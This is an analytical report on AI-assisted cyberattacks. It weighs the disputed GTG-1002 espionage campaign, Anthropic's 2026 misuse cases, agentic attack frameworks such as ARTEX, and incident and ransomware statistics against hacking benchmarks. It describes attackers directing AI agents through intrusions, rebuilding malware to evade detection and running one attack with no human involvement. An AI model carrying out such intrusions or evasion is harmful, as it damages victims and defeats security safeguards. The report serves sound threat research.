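### The dispute over GTG-1002

Security researchers were quick to object. Some of their objections concern whether the account is true, others whether it matters if it is.

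The strongest objection to the report is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. The Express Tribune reports that several analysts considered independent verification impossible without these indicators. Anthropic says it shared information privately with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, but that does not help outside readers verify the report.

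Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* says some researchers suspect the announcement was marketing, meant to make AI seem more powerful than it is. Anthropic's report does end by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. But a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to stress that its safeguards had initially failed to stop a foreign intelligence operation, or that its model had invented results. The conflict of interest is a better reason to doubt the report's adjectives and percentage than to doubt that the campaign took place.

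Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the claim of autonomy. He told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can" when legitimate users had to put up with refusals, flattery and nonsense. This was a reasonable argument from experience at the time. But the attackers may have gotten a lot of nonsense too and checked for it, as Anthropic's account suggests.

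The remaining critics accept the facts but question their importance. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Ars Technica compared Claude to Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that, it argued, never made attackers much more capable. Anthropic acknowledges that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software and that its custom work went into connecting those tools to Claude. The disagreement is over whether running familiar tools faster, with fewer people, is a significant change.

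Ars Technica also asked what the automation was worth if so few attacks succeeded. A low success rate is a problem only if each attempt takes a lot of money or effort. Nobody can answer Ars Technica's other question, whether people might have done better, because there is no comparison group of similar targets attacked by hand.

Official attention gave the story more authority but added little evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", a more careful description than Anthropic's, but cited the company's report as its basis. Logan Graham of Anthropic then testified at a joint subcommittee hearing on 17 December. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, a commentary on the hearing for the security training organisation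 SANS, treats the campaign as real. He describes the victims as about 30 American targets, although Anthropic had placed them in several countries, a kind of discrepancy that can arise when everyone relies on a single source.

The campaign also has an entry in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. MITRE describes the group as having a "likely China nexus" and lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. All 26 cite the same source, and the details match those in Anthropic's report. The entry therefore shows that MITRE found the account credible enough to catalogue, but not that anyone besides Anthropic saw the attack.

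### Malware that queries a model

In a second type of case, the malware contacts a language model while running on the victim's computer and uses the reply to decide what to do next.

In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, reported that emails sent to government officials carried a malicious program called LAMEHUG. The program sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands that came back. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. Anyone with a copy of the program can see that it queries a model, so the evidence on that point is unusually solid. But its developers had written the requests in advance, and the tasks were routine, such as gathering information about the computer and copying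 documents. An ordinary script could have done the same, so the case is clearer evidence that attackers used AI than that AI made them more capable.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from the company's threat intelligence group, reported on 5 November that attackers had begun using AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour as they run. It called this a new phase in the abuse of AI. In February 2026, however, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what Google had seen in the last quarter of 2025 as "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept", with gains mainly in productivity.

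Google's language changed again in May, when the company described a transition to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), a summary by one of Google's analysts, gives the most specific finding. For the first time, Google had caught a criminal group using a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that Google believed AI had helped to develop. Developing exploits is the skill that exploitation benchmarks are designed to measure. However, AI's involvement was the analysts' judgement, not something they had observed directly.

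### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers malicious cyber activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, as well as other kinds of misuse, including some in biology. The attackers used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they are not a sample of typical misuse.

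GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers its findings on the group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. AI helped at every stage, including drawing up lists of targets, running commands directly on victims' systems, and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until it evaded detection again. Evasion was a central use of AI for this capable state actor, and few benchmarks test it.

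People made each targeting decision in GTG-20006 and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows. The group copied email from at least eight organisations and took the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Microsoft had published its own report in July on one of the group's methods, which involved hotel internet networks. That report gives some outside support for the intrusions, but not for Anthropic's account of what the AI did.

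GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software supplier and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. The same attacker also copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In a third, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

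The attackers typically set a general goal and left Claude to work out how an unfamiliar system was organised. They often didn't fully understand the system themselves, which is a sign of real uplift. But most of these intrusions began with stolen credentials rather than a new exploit. A benchmark that measures exploit-building would therefore not have tested the skill usually used in the first step, although a cyber range that starts inside a network would have been closer to the later steps.

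Three other operations in the report fit the exploitation benchmarks better or show how far small groups could get:

- GTG-10007 consisted of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about 50 organisations and got into several, including an education-technology company.
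- GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who, in spring 2026, pursued 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. Claude helped to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four websites.
- GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It was hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt to do so failed.

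The September report is easier to check than its predecessor because it includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups. It also explicitly discusses uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, but still does not compare the groups with similar attackers working without AI.

Anthropic adds two caveats. First, people kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, particularly which targets to choose and how to make money from the results. Second, autonomy didn't determine severity, as a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. A benchmark that rewards working without supervision may therefore predict the number of attacks better than the severity of the worst ones.

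### Ready-made attack frameworks

In late 2026 attackers increasingly used ready-made software called agentic frameworks for intrusions. These frameworks split an operator's goal into steps and have AI agents carry them out. Anyone can download one, and several of the best-known were built for authorised security testing.

Google reported two highly automated attacks, the first in the September edition of its tracker. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), a financially motivated attacker used a system of several AI agents to steal thousands of third-party credentials.

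Google described the second in its November report. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack to run from start to finish without human involvement. Researchers named the system exploit_agent. It watched for newly published security fixes, inferred which flaws they repaired, and wrote and launched exploits for them. It combined leading commercial models with others that the attackers ran themselves. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

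Google's claim of automation covers only the running of the attack, since people built the system and supplied its access to AI models. The attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code, and Google did not name a group or a state. Google also has a commercial interest in the findings. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which it released the same day, presents them alongside Google's AI defence product. But Google's investigators had recovered the attackers' code, which is better evidence of automation than an inference from the speed of requests. They also found that such tools succeed despite leaving conspicuous traces, so an AI system may not need stealth, at least against weakly defended websites.

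Much of the activity that autumn involved ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July 2026. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes two campaigns by groups based in or aligned with China. On 21 October Microsoft reported that one of the groups, Storm-0940, had used ARTEX in compromising the software company ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, and in several attacks the group gained privileged access in under three hours. The security firm CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign by Vapor Panda, which targeted over 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

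Microsoft was the most candid about the limits of its evidence in its account of an attack on an unnamed internet provider, published on 1 December. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker was querying subscriber names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first recovered command, and placed hidden access points on three further servers within 13 minutes. Whenever something failed, the attacker quickly tried a variation. Microsoft found that the compromised machines were communicating with an address that hosted a console for CyberStrikeAI, another testing framework. This ties the attack to an AI tool but, as Microsoft points out, doesn't show which actions the AI performed or how it and the operator divided the work. The speed and persistence suggest automation, but they are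 the same kind of indirect evidence that Anthropic used for GTG-1002.

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using such frameworks since at least October against governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world. In an alert on 13 November, it had already traced malicious use of ARTEX to August. In the December warning, the FBI named no victims, gave no number of incidents, and said that humans still direct the tools. A few days earlier, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks, some of them at federal agencies. CISA did not separate attempted attacks from successful ones. In its view, attackers are using the same techniques, but the frameworks change the tempo of attacks and let them reach more organisations at once.

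### What the later cases imply for GTG-1002

None of these organisations has confirmed the GTG-1002 campaign itself. Anthropic has slightly softened its attribution. Its September 2026 report refers to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, a qualification missing from the original report. The 80–90% figure is no easier to check than it was in 2025.

The general pattern Anthropic described now has much better support. Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, whose evidence is independent of Anthropic's, have all reported attackers using AI agents in live intrusions. The FBI describes the same division of labour as the 2025 report, with people choosing targets and supervising while software carries out the steps. Tentler's doubt that attackers could get models to do this now looks wrong as a general claim. It could still be right about September 2025, because the attackers of late 2026 had better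 models and more mature scaffolds.

Beaumont's point about novelty has held up better. CISA says much the same about the frameworks of 2026, and Anthropic itself now writes that the attacks are familiar but their economics have changed. The change in economics also answers the objection about low success rates. Vapor Panda planted malware at only a small fraction of its targets, but an attacker can tolerate many failures if agents do most of the work.

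### Dates, models and evidence

Comparing these cases with benchmark milestones requires knowing when each intrusion happened and which model the attacker used. The public record is often vague about both.

| Case | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when | Model or tool | What people did | Basis for the AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | July 2025 | CERT-UA, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Wrote the malware and its fixed requests | The program itself |
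| GTG-2002 | June or July 2025 | Anthropic, August 2025 | Claude Code | Supplied methods and directed the operation | Usage records |
| GTG-1002 | Detected September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Code | Chose targets and approved major steps | Usage records |
| GTG-20006 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude | Chose targets and adjusted workflows | Usage records |
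| GTG-50014 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude | Set general goals and handled extortion | Usage records |
| Storm-0940 | By October 2026 | Microsoft, October 2026 | ARTEX | Directed the framework | Microsoft's investigation |
| Vapor Panda | October 2026 | CrowdStrike, October 2026 | ARTEX | Directed the framework | CrowdStrike's investigation |
| exploit_agent | By November 2026 | Google, November 2026 | Several models, commercial and self-hosted | Built and configured the system | Recovered code |
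| Internet provider | By November 2026 | Microsoft, December 2026 | CyberStrikeAI | Unclear | Console at the attacker's address |

In its two 2025 reports, Anthropic named Claude Code but not the model version behind it, so nobody outside the company can look up that model's benchmark scores. The framework cases have a similar problem because ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are scaffolds, and what they can do depends largely on the model inside them.

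Disclosure also comes late. Anthropic took about two months to publish its findings on GTG-1002, and its September 2026 report included activity up to nine months old. Attackers had been misusing ARTEX for about three months when the FBI issued its first alert. Most intrusions from the autumn of 2026 are therefore probably not yet in the public record.

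## Counting incidents and measuring losses

Slow disclosure is only one reason an intrusion may be missing from the record. An AI-assisted intrusion is counted only if someone notices it, finds signs of AI and decides to publish, and the person who runs an incident tracker then finds the report and grades it. Cases drop out at each of these four steps. Suppose half survive each step, so one intrusion in 16 reaches the tracker. If investigators get better at spotting AI, and 80% of cases survive that step instead of 50%, the tracker's count grows by 60% even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

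### From intrusion to data point

Incident counts probably cover extortion better than espionage, because an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid, whereas a spy hopes the victim never finds out.

Signs of AI use are harder to find. Investigators usually have to infer it from the style or speed of an intruder's work, and AI developers can see only the use of models they host. Attackers abuse commercial models, use stolen AI credentials, run open-weight models themselves, or buy access to tools built for cybercrime, according to a report by the security firm Check Point, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026). When attackers use stolen credentials, the developer may at first see only a legitimate customer's account. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers who run open-weight models escape oversight altogether.

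Much of what the public knows therefore comes from AI companies. Even Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, one of the largest of its kind, cited evidence of attackers' AI use "as reported by the AI platforms themselves", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The record probably over-represents closed models, which also tend to have the highest benchmark scores. If many attackers had switched to open-weight models, a researcher matching incidents to models might miss the change and so overestimate how advanced a model an attacker needs.

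Most misuse that companies find never becomes a public case. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is nearly three times the number of incidents in the tracker described below, which covers all companies over almost four years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one attacker can open several accounts and some of the banned users may never have attacked anyone. Still, Anthropic has described only a few operations in detail. Victims usually have even less reason to publish, because disclosure can lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

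Each incident tracker has its own rules. The AI Incident Database, a research project covering all kinds of harm from AI, held 1,140 incidents in total in 2025. That year, a mostly automated tracker run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was adding about 330 a month (Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives both figures). EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents, leaves out many criminal ransomware attacks on companies because it concentrates on incidents with political significance. MIT uses a language model to classify voluntary reports for its tracker, and warns that the trends are only indicative.

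Automation can also let in entries that aren't incidents. The OECD monitor's *AI Drives Majority of Global Security Breaches in 2026* (2026) describes a survey rather than a particular attack. The survey, by Gigamon, a company that sells network monitoring, put AI's involvement at 83% of reported breaches. The automatically generated reason for including the entry was that breaches are harmful events and the article linked them to AI.

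### The AI Hacking Incidents tracker

The most useful public record to compare with hacking benchmarks is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker that the security writer Daniel Miessler launched in November 2026. Each entry is one operation, reported by a model provider, security firm, government or news outlet, in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. The tracker had 289 entries by 17 November.

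| Year | Reports | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The third column corresponds roughly to AI-executed intrusions. It combines 25 operations that AI ran on its own with 67 semi-autonomous ones. In the other 197 operations, AI only assisted a person.

The tracker grades 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. "Confirmed" means someone with direct evidence, such as the model's provider or the victim, has stated that AI was used. Anthropic's statement would therefore be enough to grade the disputed espionage campaign of 2025 as confirmed, even without an independent check. "Strong" means a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as code style. Only 57 entries (20%) have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and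 31 are known only through an incident database. Only 119 entries identify the model, which limits any comparison with benchmark scores.

The tracker also covers more than hacking. Judging by their titles, all five entries from 2023 and ten of the 27 from 2024 concern deepfakes (cloned voices or faked video), including a fake kidnapping and several calls from imitation chief executives. A fraudster can run these schemes without breaking into a computer, and no hacking benchmark measures the ability to do so. Five more of the 2024 entries are state-linked groups that used ChatGPT. OpenAI disclosed all five together that February, so one announcement supplied almost a fifth of the year's total.

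Miessler's second site, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), lists 154 open-source frameworks that attackers can download. Reports of real attacks mention 14 of them, used by 26 groups, and tie seven to confirmed breaches. These numbers depend on the same reporting, so attackers may have used some of the other 140 unnoticed.

### Why the share is more informative than the count

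The number of reports more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, with six weeks of 2026 left. But interest in AI-assisted attacks also grew greatly after Anthropic's disclosures, and more people looking for such attacks would find more of them. The share of reports in which AI did attack work is less sensitive to this. If security firms start publishing twice as many cases of every kind, the count doubles but the share doesn't change. Miessler's launch note gave 286 reports, three fewer than the site, and said AI did attack work in 78 of the 174 from 2026, but the 2026 share was 45% in both.

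A share can still mislead if reporters become more interested in one kind of case than in the other. By 2026 a phishing email written with a chatbot was hardly news, whereas an AI agent breaking into a network was. In 2025 there were 13 reports in which AI did attack work and 67 in which it didn't, a ratio of 0.19 to 1. In 2026 the ratio was 79 to 98, or 0.81 to 1. If the true mix of attacks had not changed, cases with AI doing the work would have had to become about four times as likely to be recorded, relative to the others, in a single year. Some shift in interest is plausible, but it seems unlikely to have been large enough to explain the whole rise.

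The absence of such cases in 2024 is also unlikely to be chance. If the true share had been 16% that year too, the probability of seeing none in 27 independent reports would be under 1%. The reports aren't fully independent, as OpenAI's batch of five shows, but there are still no such cases among the 17 reports left after removing the ten about deepfakes.

Classification is another weakness. Miessler's project began in late 2026, so its entries for 2024 rely on reports by people who may not have asked how much of the work AI was doing. Investigators now look for this, and "agentic" has become a popular marketing term, so recent cases may be more likely to get that label. The mix of cases also matters, because a year with many deepfake frauds will have a lower share of agentic cases even if hackers use AI just as they did before.

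Counts and shares can move in opposite directions. According to the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention while making up a smaller share of all AI news. For hacking, both the count and the share have risen. AI was therefore probably doing attack work much more often in 2026 than in 2024, but we can't conclude that it did such work in 45% of all AI-assisted attacks, because nobody knows how many less visible cases went unreported.

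### PromptLock, a laboratory prototype

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to see whether antivirus products recognise them. The program contained written instructions for an open-weight OpenAI model to inspect files, copy data and write the ransom note.

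CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* reports that ESET claimed to have discovered the malware "in the wild", a phrase that normally means criminals are using it. But ESET also told CyberScoop at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept. ESET knew nothing about the file's origin except that a user in the United States had uploaded it. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* is less cautious, reporting that ESET judged the files to be functional ransomware made by malicious actors.

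The uploader turned out to be a research team at New York University that had built the program to test whether a language model could plan and carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish. The team had put it on VirusTotal during final testing without marking it as academic work. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The prototype did not work outside the laboratory.

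ESET corrected its posts but stood by the claim that this was the first known AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible as a description of the code, but the code had not been used in an attack. Md Raz, the project's lead author, told CyberScoop that presenting the program as in the wild had "really made coverage widespread".

There was strong evidence that the ransomware used AI, because anyone could read the instructions to the model inside the file. There was no evidence of who had made it or whether they had used it on anyone. A tracker that relied on the first headlines would have recorded an attack. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classifies the case as a hazard, the OECD monitor's category for credible harm that has not yet happened.

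### The withdrawn 80% figure

A second false alarm lasted for months. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI had driven 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four researchers worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at the security company Safe Security. They linked 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks they had collected (80.83%) to what they called "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

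The paper names eight groups that it labels as AI-enabled, beginning with LockBit (815 attacks) and RansomHub (548). The totals for the eight add up to exactly 2,272, the paper's own figure. The paper therefore counted every attack by these groups, without requiring evidence that AI had played a part in each one.

The labels were also weak. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. It also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered malware, though both were conventional programs from 2017. Of the eight groups, only Funksec has a cited source whose title describes it as powered by AI. Counting only Funksec would give 74 attacks out of 2,811, or 2.6%, assuming AI was involved in all 74.

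Others repeated the figure without checking it. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and described AI agents running whole ransomware campaigns autonomously. Kevin Beaumont then publicly attacked the MIT Sloan paper. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his argument that incident response companies keep reporting that attackers get in through "the classics", such as stolen credentials and unpatched equipment. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

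MIT Sloan had removed the paper by early November. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* says the accompanying blog post was also given a more neutral title. AI's true share remains unknown because the data never contained the information needed to calculate it, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the share was near zero.

Reports still confuse attacks by groups that use AI with attacks that used AI. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. This figure could rise just because a busy group tried AI for the first time, if all its other attacks then counted too. Vendor surveys have a different problem, which is that organisations often can't observe whether an attacker used AI. ExtraHop's *AI Cyberattacks in 2026* (2026) found that AI-enhanced attacks had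 targeted 40% of organisations in the past year. That isn't directly comparable with Gigamon's 83%, which is a share of breaches, and it's unclear from either figure how respondents could tell that AI was involved.

### Ransomware victims and payments

Measures of total damage count losses whatever the cause, so they don't depend on detecting whether an attack used AI. Some of the most frequently updated data covers ransomware. Gangs name victims on web pages called leak sites to pressure them into paying, and researchers count the names.

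Three ransomware counts set records in the third quarter of 2026. Comparitech found 2,627 claimed attacks (Coker (2026), *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), GuidePoint Security counted 2,760 victims (Hinton (2026), *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*), and Check Point counted 2,830 (Pogorelec (2026), *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). The highest count is 8% above the lowest. Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* treats such counts as a lower bound on the true total. A victim who pays quickly may never appear on a leak site, though gangs can also invent or exaggerate victims.

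Estimates of growth differ more. The security firm Malwarebytes reported that ransomware attacks rose 8% in 2025 (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, reports a rise of about 50% in claimed attacks for the same year. Either increase would have made 2025 a record year, but they would lead to very different conclusions about whether attacks had sped up as models improved.

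Trent cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that victims paid roughly $820 million in 2025, 8% less than the year before. The share of victims who paid fell to a record low of about 28%. If attacks rose by half while payments fell 8%, gangs earned about 39% less per claimed attack.

GuidePoint saw something similar in the cases it negotiated. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, its caseload grew from 18 to 29, but the share of clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21%. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. That works out to about nine payments totalling $2.2 million in the earlier quarter and six totalling $1.9 million in the later one. The sample is tiny and skewed towards severe attacks, so it adds only a little to Chainalysis's much broader estimate.

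A researcher testing whether benchmark scores track harm from ransomware could get opposite answers depending on the measure. The number of victims listed on leak sites has risen along with scores, while ransom payments fell in 2025. Neither measure captures the whole loss. Payments omit the cost of interrupted business and rebuilt systems, and leak-site counts treat an attack on a dentist's office the same as one on a hospital chain.

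One gang can also move the totals without any help from AI. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how a gang called CL0P buys an exploit for a widely used business product, steals data from as many of its users as possible, and extorts each of them. CL0P first did this in 2021, hitting more than 100 organisations, and its fifth such campaign came in late 2025. Other gangs barely need exploits. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warned in October that several groups were phoning senior lawyers and tricking them into giving up data. Coveware expected the campaign to affect most of America's 100 largest law firms. Improvements in how well AI models build exploits would explain little of that campaign's effect.

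### Reported losses and breaches

The broadest loss figure comes from the FBI, which adds up what victims report to its internet crime complaint centre. The total rose by about a third in 2024, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion, and by about a quarter in 2025, to nearly $21 billion. Growth was faster in 2024, when Miessler's tracker lists no case of AI doing attack work. AI may have contributed in other ways, for example by helping fraudsters write messages, but losses were already climbing quickly before AI agents began breaking into networks.

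Much of the FBI's loss total comes from fraud that requires no hacking, such as fake investment schemes. The total is a poor outcome measure for testing hacking benchmarks, because the other losses could hide a large change in losses from intrusions.

Breach data are closer to the subject but harder to turn into a trend. Verizon's 2026 study, which Trent also summarises, found ransomware in 48% of the breaches it examined, and 69% of those victims refused to pay. Because these are shares of the cases Verizon collected, they show which kinds of breach are common but not how many breaches occurred worldwide.

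### Recorded and exploited flaws

Statistics on software flaws are closest to what exploitation benchmarks test. Publicly recorded flaws get an identifier called a CVE number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. The site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching. This is strong evidence that AI has gained a real-world skill that benchmarks also measure, but researchers and software companies use that skill to repair flaws too. In October Microsoft published advisories for 1,415 flaws, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had already exploited only one of the 1,415.

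VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws doubled, the number exploited also doubled. It works out at about 670 for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026 so far. If AI had only been finding obscure flaws that attackers had no use for, the share should have fallen by about half.

Other counts show a smaller increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites figures from Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit. Recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's official list of exploited flaws rose 37%, so additions fell by about a third as a share of recorded flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that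 pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025 and a larger rise than in additions to CISA's list.

The lists differ partly because their compilers see different attacks. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes decoy systems that VulnCheck set up in November to imitate a widely used program for medical records. Attackers exploited eight of the program's flaws on these decoys, five of them within 24 hours of the flaws being assigned numbers. VulnCheck added all eight to its own list, but none was on CISA's list when Baines wrote in December. A company that deploys more decoys will find more exploited flaws even if attackers do nothing new.

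The number of recorded flaws is also biased, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds records without adding attacks. For that reason Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and their exploitation, shows the two counts side by side and does not divide one by the other. VulnCheck's 1.4% is more useful as a reason not to equate discovery with attack than as a precise measure of danger.

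Even a real rise in exploitation doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are using AI. When a defender uses AI to find a flaw and publishes it, attackers can exploit it with ordinary tools on unpatched systems. AI would then have contributed to the harm without anyone misusing it. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck finding from July that suggests this had happened to only a few of the flaws AI had found.

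Attackers may benefit more directly as well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Greig that attackers might find it easier to have AI study published patches and turn known flaws into attacks than to discover new flaws. The statistics fit her explanation about as well as the one about defenders' disclosures.

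### The missing comparison with a world without AI

According to Bengio and colleagues, most evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which can seldom show whether AI or something unrelated caused a trend. A rise in recorded attacks could also reflect better detection. They concluded in February 2026 that it was uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks.

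They did judge that AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025. Its contribution to the theft of data and credentials over the same period, in which they include ransomware, appeared limited and probably secondary to other factors, although some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. These judgements predate the attack frameworks of late 2026, so they may now understate AI's role.

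Estimating AI's effect requires a figure for what would have happened without AI. GuidePoint counted 2,760 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026. If there would have been 2,400 without AI, then AI increased the number by 15%. If there would have been 2,900, because defenders also use AI to stop some attacks, then AI reduced the number by about 5%. The total is consistent with either case. Three competent counts of that quarter also differ by about 200 victims, so an effect smaller than that would be hard to detect even if we knew how many victims there would have been without AI.

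Known cases of AI doing attack work are too few to show whether AI explains much of the ransomware total. Miessler's tracker has 79 for 2026. If each had been a ransomware attack with one victim, they would make up about 3% of GuidePoint's total for a single quarter. The share could be higher, because one operation can hit many organisations, as when a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of one supplier. But for AI attacks to explain much of the total, most of them would have to be missing from the record. That is possible because many cases are never published, but it is an assumption about unseen attacks, not evidence that AI is responsible.

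Comparing kinds of attack would be more informative than comparing yearly totals. Suppose exploitation of newly published flaws sped up soon after attackers gained access to models that were better at it, while attacks using stolen passwords continued at the same pace. Better detection or a general rise in crime would not easily explain that difference. AI also helps attackers sort and test stolen passwords, so the comparison would understate AI's effect. Analysts would also need to know which models the attackers had.

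## Did the benchmark milestones come before the misuse?

For GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, the benchmark milestone came anywhere from nine months before the attack to seven months after it, depending on which milestone a researcher picks and how they date the attack. The milestones that best match what the AI did came about three months before the attack. This somewhat supports the view that benchmark progress precedes misuse, but most of the people who connected the two did so after the attack.

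### What a lead time depends on

Before calculating a lead time, a researcher has to make four choices.

The milestone might be a good score on hacking puzzles or the first complete takeover of a simulated network, which came many months after the good scores. The incident might be the first attack in which AI carried out any steps against a victim, or the first in which it did most of them. In Anthropic's two cases from 2025, AI carried out some of the steps in the extortion operation (GTG-2002) and most of them in the espionage campaign, which came two or three months later.

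When testing whether the capability came first, it is better to date an incident from the start of the attack than from its disclosure. Using the disclosure date adds the time investigators took to every lead time.

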